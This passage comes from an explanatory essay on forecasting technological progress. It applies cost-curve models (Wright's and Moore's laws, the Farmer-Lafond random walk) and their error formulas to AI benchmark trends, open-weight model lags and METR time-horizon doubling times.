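The Nordhaus formula combines the two most successful formulas and fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Time and cumulative production rise together, so the formula cannot separate their effects and ends up fitting noise. The formula that uses both annual and cumulative production probably had the same problem to a lesser degree.

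The ranking matters less than it seems, because forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the five remaining formulas. Wright's law also had an advantage, since it predicts the cost at a given level of production and the researchers already knew the actual production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

Nagy and colleagues found that the costs of many ordinary products, including beer, fall roughly exponentially, though computer hardware improves unusually fast. This suggests that exponential improvement is not rare, contrary to a remark they quote from Bill Gates, who also said that information technology has spoiled people.

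### Cost as a random walk

The solar data in that study ended in 2009, after several years of rising prices. Nagy and colleagues forecast from a trend line fitted to the whole record, so their forecast for 2010 was far below the latest price. A buyer that year could reasonably have questioned why the price would return to the line so quickly.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the latest price instead. They treat the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

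y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

In a random walk, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by the drift μ plus a random shock n_t, which has mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. If a shortage raises the price by 20%, the random walk forecasts for all later years also rise by 20%, whereas a trend line's forecast for five years ahead doesn't change. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

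To make a forecast, they estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes and multiply it by τ, the number of years ahead. The average of the yearly changes is simply the total change divided by m, so only the first and last prices affect it. If K is known and the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of the forecast is:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. Each year's shock adds K² to the variance, so τ years add K²τ, and more past data can't reduce this. The second term comes from not knowing the true drift. The forecaster estimates it by averaging m past changes, which has a variance of K²/m, and then multiplies that average by τ, which raises the variance to K²τ²/m. The two terms are equal when τ equals m. When τ is larger, most of the expected error comes from the error in the estimated drift.

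Shocks in consecutive years are often related. A price that rises unexpectedly one year tends to rise a little more the next, perhaps because a shortage lasts longer than a year or because an annual figure averages many monthly ones. Farmer and Lafond therefore model each year's shock as n_t = v_t + θv_(t−1), where the v's are independent and θ is the fraction of the previous year's v that carries over. Over long periods, this carryover multiplies the expected squared error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With their preferred θ of 0.63, the factor is 1.9, which makes the typical error about 38% larger. They don't adjust the central forecast for the correlation, because doing so improves accuracy by only a few percent.

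The table shows what these formulas imply for a technology with a volatility of 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar modules. Each entry is one standard deviation, expressed as the factor by which the forecast cost may be too high or too low.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes, independent shocks | 33 past changes, independent shocks | 33 past changes, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
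| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

A short record adds little error to a forecast of next year's cost, but it nearly doubles the error factor at 20 years. Forecasters with a short record also have to estimate K from the same few changes, so with five changes, a 95% range has to extend 2.8 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 2.0.

### How large the errors were

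Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies. They estimated the drift and volatility from only five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Many overlapped, so an unusual year in one technology could spoil dozens of forecasts. To allow for this, they simulated thousands of datasets of the same size and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

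The errors grew with time in the way the formula predicts, but assuming independent shocks made the predicted squared errors about half the size of the actual ones. Setting θ to 0.63 made the two match closely over nearly the whole 20 years.

Farmer and Lafond then divided each error by its predicted size and compared the distribution of the results with the theoretical one, a stricter test than counting how many forecasts fell inside a single range. The fit was good. In simulations where the model was exactly true, 16% to 21% of the artificial datasets deviated from the theory at least as much as the real data did, depending on how they measured deviation. Roughly the right share of errors therefore fell within the predicted ranges, including about 95% within the 95% range. Over the longest periods, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, but this bias was not statistically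 significant up to 11 years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ to make the model match the overall size of the errors, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. When they estimated θ from the correlations in the data, they got about 0.25, but the errors were larger than the model predicts at that value. The higher value they chose may partly make up for something the model leaves out, such as changes in the drift. In practice, it still gives more realistic ranges than assuming independent shocks.

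I think the choice of technologies is a bigger problem. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined cane sugar. They judged this from the full record, which includes the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict. Someone making a forecast early in the record could not have known which technologies to remove. The test therefore shows how well the method works for technologies that keep improving, and it probably understates the risk that an early fall in cost will stop.

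Some of the 53 technologies had abrupt shifts in trend, and the forecast errors include their effects. These shifts were not common or large enough to make forecasting useless. The errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past changes they used from 4 to 16, by about as much as they would if the drift were constant, so on average the older data were still informative.

There are exceptions. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of reaching orbit, finds signs that around 2010 launch costs began to fall more with each doubling of cumulative payload. Its central projection, from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040, assumes that the payload sent to orbit keeps growing at its average rate since then. A forecaster has to decide whether a recent change is a new trend or a run of good luck, and the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's sample give reason to be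 cautious about calling it a trend.

Volatility was also higher for technologies that improved faster. A straight line fitted to the 53 technologies gives K = 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ|, where K is volatility and μ is drift, and explains 87% of the variation in volatility. The error in a forecast date, in years, is roughly the error in cost divided by the drift. At a drift of −0.05, the line gives a volatility of 0.058, so a typical shock equals about 14 months of progress. At a drift of −0.5, volatility is 0.40 and a typical shock equals nearly 10 months. A technology that improves ten times as fast will reach a given price much sooner, but for forecasts the same number of years ahead, its predicted date is only slightly more precise.

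### What production figures add

Wright's law should forecast better than Moore's law because it uses more information. Lafond and colleagues tested this on 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 products. They left out DNA sequencing because they had no production data for it, and electric ranges because production had not grown. They used the same kind of random walk, but made each year's change in cost depend on the growth of cumulative production. Their Wright's law forecasts also used the true production figures for the years being forecast.

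Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. Most of the gain came at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. The two methods' errors were usually similar in size and direction. For solar modules, knowing the growth in production lowered the unexplained yearly variation only from 0.153 to 0.145.

This is because cumulative production grows smoothly. To measure how strongly production affects cost, researchers need periods of both fast and slow production growth. If production always grows at about the same rate, they can't distinguish a large effect of production from steady improvement over time. Milk is an extreme example. Its cumulative production grew by only about 0.7% a year, a rate at which doubling takes about a century, while its measure of progress, which was performance rather than price, improved by about 2% a year.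 Taken literally, the fitted curve implies an 83% improvement with each doubling of cumulative production. It seems much more likely that dairy farming improved for other reasons.

Lafond and colleagues do not claim that production causes costs to fall, because cheaper products also sell better, which would create the same correlation. If production does cause the improvement, a government can make it happen sooner by buying more of the product, and forecasters can use Wright's law to estimate how much sooner. When forecasts assume that production will keep growing as before, Lafond and colleagues recommend Moore's law because it is simpler and almost as accurate.

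Predicting a date with Wright's law also requires forecasting production, which may be just as hard. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this Oxford group's work on cost models. The group has since also studied how technologies spread. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) use S-shaped growth curves to forecast how much energy solar power will supply per year by 2050. Their median forecast is about 85 petawatt-hours, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today, and their 90% range runs from 18 to 290, a factor of 16.

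### Solar, nuclear and coal

Solar modules and nuclear power entered practical use at about the same time. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells powered the Vanguard I satellite in 1958. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost 82 cents, down by a factor of about 2,330. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States varied widely from plant to plant but generally rose by a factor of two or three.

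Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three, and in 2015 it was about the same as in 1890. This history is consistent with a random walk with no drift. A forecaster could still have picked out decades in which coal seemed to be getting steadily cheaper or more expensive.

To forecast solar module prices, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes up to 2013, with a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and correlated shocks. Their formula gives a median price of about 15 cents a watt in 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.13. It also gives a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, despite more than half a century of falling prices.

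They also estimated when solar modules would become cheaper than a hypothetical competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not improving. This is the same calculation as for a benchmark gap. The gap is log(3), or 1.10, and it closes by 0.10 a year, so the central estimate is 11 years, or 2024. But the uncertainty is large. Even if the competitor's price never changes, their formula gives about a 22% chance that solar will still be more expensive after 20 years.

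The choice of what to extrapolate can matter as much as the rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer collected about 20,000 data points on solar and onshore wind costs in dozens of countries and split the cost of electricity into its parts. Since 1990, solar modules have become about 12% cheaper each year, and so has the rest of a solar installation, including other equipment, labor and permits. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen.

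Extending the overall trend in wind costs would therefore overestimate how far they will fall. As turbines get cheaper, the costs that do not fall make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off near $35. Coal-fired electricity has a similar limit, since fuel makes up about 40% of its cost and fuel costs have no downward trend.

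Forecasters who split a technology into parts have to make further assumptions. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, shows that forecasts can differ substantially even when they assume the same learning rate. The result depends on whether progress in one region or design carries over to others, and on which costs it affects. No single set of assumptions is right for every technology, so forecasters should try several.

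### Trend models and expert judgment

For energy costs, the evidence so far suggests that a formula with two parameters predicts better than experts do, even though experts know about new designs, shortages and planned factories, none of which appear in a price series.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared expert and model-based forecasts for six energy technologies with costs observed in 2019. The expert forecasts came from structured surveys, and the models applied versions of Moore's and Wright's laws to data up to various earlier dates. The technologies were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.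 None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead.

The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues found that experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models' ranges. This suggests overconfidence, since the narrower ranges had done worse in the 2019 comparison.

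Both approaches were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think that new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither past data nor experts had captured. If so, the five errors are not independent, because the same push for clean energy could have lowered several of the costs at once. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts had the opposite bias, as progress was slightly slower than the trend. Together, the two results give no good reason to shift every trend forecast earlier or later.

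Experts have also been too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. They say vested interests and herding may bias expert opinion, but they still recommend using it alongside trend models.

It may help to ask experts instead how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2024) uses the cost records of technologies with similar ratings to estimate how quickly a technology's cost will fall. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar modules, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The researchers tested the method on costs that were already known, so it still needs a test on future costs.

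Longer-range forecasts usually predict that something will exist by a certain time, without predicting its cost. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts from the 1960s. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright attributes this to computing's sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already established by 1967 and which forecasters could extend.

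That is encouraging for trend extrapolation in computing, but we know only in hindsight that the trend was sustained. Forecasters can also raise their hit rate by predicting things that are nearly certain, so Albright's 80% and the ranges in Meng and colleagues' study measure different kinds of success.

### What carries over to AI

The treatment of uncertainty is the most useful part of this work for AI forecasting. A forecaster can start from the latest result, use a simple trend, and widen the range to allow for a short record and for shocks that last more than a year. Applying the error formula to an AI date takes further steps, but its second term is already a reason for caution about long forecasts. METR's time horizons go back only to 2019, so a ten-year forecast would depend heavily on a rate estimated from a shorter period.

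Costs also have better units than benchmark scores. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in 1980 and 2020, and halving its price always means the same money buys twice as much. Costs can still be hard to compare over time. Farmer and Lafond point out that televisions have improved greatly in quality, and that making power plants cleaner and safer has raised their costs. These problems are much worse for AI scores, including time horizons.

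AI progress is also unusually fast. A time horizon that doubles every seven months has a drift of about 1.19 a year. Among Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, DNA sequencing improved fastest, at 0.84, and transistors were at 0.50. The comparison is rough because task length and cost are different quantities, but it puts the AI trend outside the range in which they tested the method. If volatility keeps rising with speed, yearly departures from the trend should be large.

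People also record AI progress differently. The price of solar modules can rise, as it did in the 2000s. An AI frontier tracks the best result so far, so it never falls. An unusually good model raises it permanently, and a disappointing one has no effect. Shocks to the frontier are therefore lopsided, unlike those in the random walk, and the systems below a smooth frontier may vary considerably.

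We also don't know which group of technologies AI belongs to. The 53 have long records of improvement partly because researchers removed those that did not improve. Lafond and colleagues also warn of a strong sample bias because their data come from published studies of experience curves, and researchers doing such studies had reason to pick technologies that followed one. AI has improved quickly for years, which makes it more like solar modules than coal so far, but researchers selected the 53 after seeing their records, which they cannot yet do for AI's future progress.

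AI forecasters also face a version of the choice between Moore's and Wright's laws. As long as training compute grows exponentially, measuring progress against compute or against time will give similar dates. If companies can no longer increase their spending on chips at the same rate, a forecast based on time alone will give dates that are too early, unless better algorithms make up the difference. We can't estimate the size of that effect for AI from the energy data. The Oxford Martin School describes a research program, with Lafond as its contact, that will collect data on AI's performance and spread alongside data on energy.

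## Calculating a date and its uncertainty

A forecaster who has a scale, a rate of progress and a measure of volatility can turn a benchmark gap into a range of dates. But many of the figures people quote describe the past. For example, "this system is six months behind" means that the frontier had the same score six months ago. A lag like this is safer than a forecast because it describes something that has already happened, and calculating it doesn't require a rate or a scale with equal steps, only which of two scores is higher and when each system came out.

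### Reading a lag off past scores

Most published lags compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

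On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before, so Kimi was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

After each release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the other 29 days passed between then and December 3. Release-day lags, such as Raschka's 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, are therefore low points.

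Lags also differ between subjects. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so the closed frontier passed 160 between those two releases. By October it had reached 171.

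These results don't contradict Raschka's figure of three months, because they concern a narrower set of skills and an earlier date, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

The rule for deciding when one model has matched another can matter just as much. In an analysis of general ability from January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. It resampled its benchmark scores many times, recalculated the ECI each time, and counted an open-weight model as matching an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months with the same models and data.

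The average difference in score over that period was 8 points. At 14 points a year, roughly the frontier's pace since late 2024, that is almost seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure. Epoch AI also gives two reasons why its lag estimates may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

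Even within cybersecurity, the measured lag depends on the type of task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against computer networks. On the short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it had only a few of these simulations.

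### Why a lag is not a forecast of catching up

Open-weight models that lag the frontier by six months will match today's frontier in six months only if their developers repeat the frontier's latest gains at the same pace. AISI warns against assuming this, because two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in cybersecurity.

People who defend computer networks still need to know roughly how long they have before such abilities are available to anyone. Adding AISI's four to seven months to April gives August to November 2026. In late October, the best open-weight model still scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, against 165 for Mythos Preview, so the early end of the range was too early, at least on that index.

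Measured lags also exclude gaps that are still open. No open-weight model had matched Fable 5.2 by December 3, so its lead will enter Raschka's record only when one does. If open-weight models stopped improving, all the release-day lags in that record would stay the same.

Extending a trend in the lag itself is riskier still. *Prediction* (Dborin, June 2026) examined the lag on the Intelligence Index, another measure from Artificial Analysis. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, then repeated the exercise on 18 of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks and found that their average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks had grown.

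The gap did not close on schedule, and Dborin, who was making a point about measurement, had not expected it to. December 3 is also the day for which Raschka calculated the 93-day lag, though on a different index.

A more careful forecast would use both groups' rates of improvement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones on METR's time horizons, with doubling times of 3.9 months for open-weight models and 5.5 months for closed ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling. Each month, open-weight models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 = 0.075 doublings on the closed ones, so they would draw level in about 11 months. This date depends on a small difference between two uncertain rates. If the open-weight doubling time is 4.5 months, the wait rises to 20 months, and if it is 5.5 months, open-weight models never catch up.

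### The arrival-time formula

To forecast when the frontier will reach a fixed threshold, start with the random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for costs, with drift μ and volatility K. If G is the gap, the time until the score first reaches the threshold has:

mean = G/μ

variance = GK²/μ³

The mean is the basic conversion, G/μ years. The variance comes from random departures from the trend, which amount to about K√T points after T years. Dividing by μ converts those points into K√T/μ years. Squaring this and substituting G/μ for T gives a variance of GK²/μ³. This derivation is rough, but the result is exact for a random walk that moves continuously with constant drift and volatility.

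Faster trends therefore give more precise dates, as long as K stays the same. Doubling μ halves the expected wait and cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 2.8. If K doubles as well, which is closer to what Farmer and Lafond found for costs, the standard deviation falls by a factor of only 1.4.

*The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI score of 174. Suppose the threshold is 202, an arbitrary number, so the gap is 28 points. At 14 points a year, the expected wait is two years. If K is 5 points, the variance is 28 × 25/14³ = 0.255, and the standard deviation is about 0.5 years.

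The distribution of arrival times has a longer tail on the late side, because slow progress leaves more time for further setbacks. The middle 90% runs from about 1.3 to 2.9 years.

The value of 5 for K is an assumption that the scores published by Epoch AI make plausible but don't establish. The best score rose by about 11 points from OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to its GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. Fable 5.2 came out 11 months later with a score about 20 points higher. Two changes are far too few to estimate a volatility, so it is useful to check how much the answer depends on K.

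| Assumed K, in ECI points | Standard deviation if the rate is certain | Standard deviation if the rate comes from five yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 years | 0.24 years |
| 5 | 0.5 years | 0.6 years |
| 10 | 1.0 years | 1.2 years |

The last column uses the error formula for cost forecasts, K²(τ + τ²/m), where m is the number of past changes and τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks. With K = 5, m = 5 and τ = 2, the formula gives 25 × (2 + 4/5) = 70. The square root is 8.4 points, or 0.6 years at 14 points a year.

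That division makes the uncertainty look more symmetric than it is. If the true rate is lower than 14, the score takes longer to reach 202, and the error keeps growing in the meantime. A better method is to plot the 95% range for the score in every future year and see when each edge crosses the threshold. If the forecaster also had to estimate K from the same five changes, the range extends 2.8 standard errors on each side. The upper edge then reaches 202 after about a year and the lower edge after more than five years, compared with the estimate of two years.

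The date also depends on the forecast's starting point. Bogaart and colleagues note that 174 was higher than the earlier trend predicted, so a forecast from a fitted trend line would start lower than a random-walk forecast. At 14 points a year, starting one point lower delays the date by 26 days, so a line 5 points below the record delays it by more than four months.

### From 16 hours to a working month

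In May 2026, the longest 50% horizon that METR considered reliable on its suite was 16 hours. If the threshold is one working month, or about 167 hours in a full-time year of 2,000 hours, a system with a 16-hour horizon must improve by a factor of 167/16 = 10.4. The base-2 logarithm of 10.4 is 3.4, so the gap is 3.4 doublings.

At one doubling every seven months, the long-run pace up to 2025, closing the gap takes about 24 months. Recent doubling times have been shorter, and at 105 days it takes about 12 months. Newer systems have already exceeded 16 hours, so the remaining gap is smaller.

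An error in the starting horizon affects the date differently from an error in the doubling time. The table shows how far the date moves when the starting horizon is set to either end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Wait at 105 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 30 months | 15 months |
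| 16 hours | 3.4 | 24 months | 12 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |

An error in the starting horizon shifts the date by the same amount for every threshold. Starting from 8.5 hours instead of 16 adds 0.9 doublings, whether the target is a working month or a working year. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings needed, so for distant thresholds it shifts the date more than an error in the starting horizon does.

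### Requiring 80% reliability

A system with a one-month horizon in this sense would still fail about half of all month-long tasks. Many users would want a higher success rate, which would take longer to reach.

METR puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%, a difference of 10.3 times, or 3.4 doublings. The gap from 16 hours to a working month happens to be the same size, so requiring 80% reliability roughly doubles the wait for month-long tasks, from 24 months to about 47 at the slower pace and from 12 months to about 23 at the faster one.

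METR publishes only the first two horizons in the table. The rows for 90% and 99% come from the formula for the curve that METR fitted to Opus 4.6, extended to these stricter requirements.

| Required success rate | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Extra doublings | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 105 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 0 | none | none |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3.4 | 24 months | 12 months |
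| 90% | 18 minutes | 5.3 | 37 months | 18 months |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 11.1 | 78 months | 38 months |

The last row is not a credible measurement. According to METR, estimating a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get. A few broken tasks could also distort the result.

The delays in the table also assume that future systems will have the same ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons as Opus 4.6. METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends, which supports a roughly constant delay. If developers make systems more consistent on long tasks, the ratio will shrink and the 80% date will move closer to the 50% date.

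Past scores offer a partial check. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Opus 4.6, released six months later, had an 80% horizon about half that long. Getting from 50% to 80% reliability on tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes therefore took more than six months.

### A forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues made a forecast of this kind in their late-2025 paper. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the paper's capability scale. Adding three years of growth at 0.55 units a year gives 4.3, close to the paper's forecast of around 4.4 for October 2028.

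To make this number easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues converted it into a time horizon, using a relation they had fitted to models with both kinds of score:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Their forecast was a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, because the ends of the interval then follow exactly from the paper's other numbers. At 0.45 units a year, the low end of the interval for the yearly rate, the capability reaches 4.00 after three years, which converts to 2.6 weeks. At the high end, 0.67, it reaches 4.66, which converts to 30 weeks. A horizon of 17 calendar weeks is 2,856 hours, or about 71 working weeks of 40 hours, so reading it as 17 working weeks would understate it by about two doublings.

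The central figure is harder to reproduce. A capability of 4.4 converts to about 11 weeks, and 17 weeks requires a capability of about 4.5. The conversion is so steep that a difference of 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by almost half.

The same arithmetic shows that the interval covers only the uncertainty in the average rate, not the chance that the best model in October 2028 will be above or below the trend. Judging by the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales, one unit in the paper equals about 23 ECI points, so the assumed K of 5 points is about 0.22 units. Over three years, random departures of that size add up to 0.38 units, enough to multiply or divide the horizon by four.

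The interval also omits uncertainty in the conversion from capability to horizon. If the conversion line's slope were 10% lower and the line still gave the same horizon for GPT-5, the horizon for a capability of 4.3 would fall by a factor of 1.8. Ho and colleagues had no models anywhere near that level to check the conversion against.

They call the forecast naive and discuss ways the trend might change. Slower growth in training compute could hold progress back, and AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. The interval doesn't account for either possibility.

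The range from 2.6 to 30 weeks is wide, but it corresponds to only about 14 months of progress. It spans 3.5 doublings, and at the paper's rate the horizon doubles about every four months. Including the omitted sources of error would make the range considerably wider.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves

All these calculations assume that the score rises linearly or that the time horizon grows exponentially. These can be the same assumption, because whether progress is linear or exponential depends on the scale. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, so a straight line on their scale is an exponential curve in hours.

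Once the scale is fixed, the choice of curve can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose the 16-hour system's horizon is currently growing at r = 0.099 a month, which corresponds to a seven-month doubling time. The three curves below all match its current horizon and growth rate.

| Curve | Horizon after t months | Two years ago | In three months | Reaches 167 hours in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
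| Linear | 16(1 + rt) | below zero | 20.8 hours | 95 months |
| Exponential | 16e^(rt) | 1.5 hours | 21.5 hours | 24 months |
| Hyperbolic | 16/(1 − rt) | 4.7 hours | 22.8 hours | 9 months |

The linear curve rises by the same number of hours every month, and the exponential curve rises by the same percentage. On the hyperbolic curve, the monthly percentage increase keeps growing, as it might if better AI systems sped up research on their successors. This curve reaches infinity after about ten months, which no real horizon can do, so it must stop matching actual progress at some point before then.

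It would take a long time to tell from new results which curve is right. After three months the predictions differ by only two hours, far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements of the best systems. By the time the difference is clear, the date predicted by the hyperbolic curve may be only a few months away.

Older results are more useful for choosing between curves, because the curves differ so much in the past. An exponential curve fits METR's results up to March 2025 much better than the others do, which is a good reason to use it as the default. That does not rule out a later change in the trend, and a curve can fit six years of data well while missing a change in the last few months.

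Progress could also slow and level off, following an S-shaped logistic curve. METR doesn't use one because it has seen no sign of slowing, and the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential. With data from only that part, small differences between measurements lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off.

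## When the rate of AI progress changes

A 28-point gap on the ECI closes in two years if the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year. If the rate instead doubles every year, rising smoothly from 14 points a year today, progress after t years is 14(2^t − 1)/ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Setting this equal to 28 gives 2^t = 2.39, so the gap closes in about 1.25 years. If the rate halves every year, all future progress adds up to 14/ln 2, or about 20 points, and the gap never closes.

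| How the rate changes | Points gained in six months | Points gained in a year | Gap closes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 8.4 | 20.2 | 1.25 years |
| Rises by half every year | 7.8 | 17.3 | 1.5 years |
| Stays the same | 7.0 | 14.0 | 2 years |
| Falls by 30% every year | 6.4 | 11.8 | 3.5 years |
| Halves every year | 5.9 | 10.1 | never |

Speeding up and slowing down by the same factor have unequal effects on the date. If the rate of progress doubles every year, the date comes nine months sooner. If it halves every year, or falls steadily by more than about 39% a year, the score is never reached. A forecaster who thinks both are possible can't average the dates, because one scenario has no date. It makes more sense to give a median, or the probability of reaching the score by each year.

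Changes in the rate of progress affect the timeline much less when the gap is small. A 7-point gap closes in about five months if the rate doubles every year, six if it stays the same and seven if it halves every year.

A change in the rate also takes a long time to show up in the scores. After six months, the doubling curve is only 1.4 points ahead of the constant one. Epoch AI has extended its trend for the ECI frontier through the end of 2026. In early November the trend is at 168, and the 90% range for a record-setting model runs from about 164 to 174. A 1.4-point difference is too small to detect against that much scatter. After a year the difference is 6.2 points, about the distance from the trend to the top of the range.

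### Five doubling times

The best-known estimate is that time horizons double every seven months. METR has since published several other estimates, which differ in the models they cover and in the version of the task suite. The last column of the table applies each estimate to the working-month example, in which the horizon has to grow from 16 to 167 hours.

| Models released | Task suite | Doubling time | Confidence interval | From 16 to 167 hours |
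|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.0 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 22 months |
| 2023 onward | Time Horizon 1.0 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days | 18 months |
| 2023 onward | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 15 months |
| 2024 onward | Time Horizon 1.0 | 109 days | not given | 12 months |
| 2024 onward | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | not given | 10 months |

METR describes the 196-day doubling time as seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. Time Horizon 1.1 alone does not provide a doubling time for the whole period because METR did not rerun the oldest models on it. METR combined the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones and again got a doubling time of 196 days.

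Part of the difference between the rows comes from the change in tasks. On the old suite, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, or one doubling every 188 days. On the new suite, it rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes between the same two models, or one doubling every 148 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers the new suite an improvement overall.

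The start date matters too, even with the same tasks. On Time Horizon 1.0, the interval for models from 2023 onward includes 196 days, so that row alone doesn't establish a speed-up. The 2024 rows show faster growth but cover fewer models, and anyone who chooses a start date after seeing the chart can easily pick the beginning of a lucky run. Between GPT-4 and early 2025, horizons also passed through most of Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, which exaggerates horizon growth in that period.

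*WeirdML Time Horizons* measures time horizons on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, using language models' estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Horizons doubled about every five months from June 2023 to February 2026, a doubling time between METR's two figures for 2023 onward. A single curve fitted the whole period well.

Forecasters have had to choose among these rates without knowing which would last. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. But in March she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a new model had already reached about 12 hours.

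### Testing for a change in the trend

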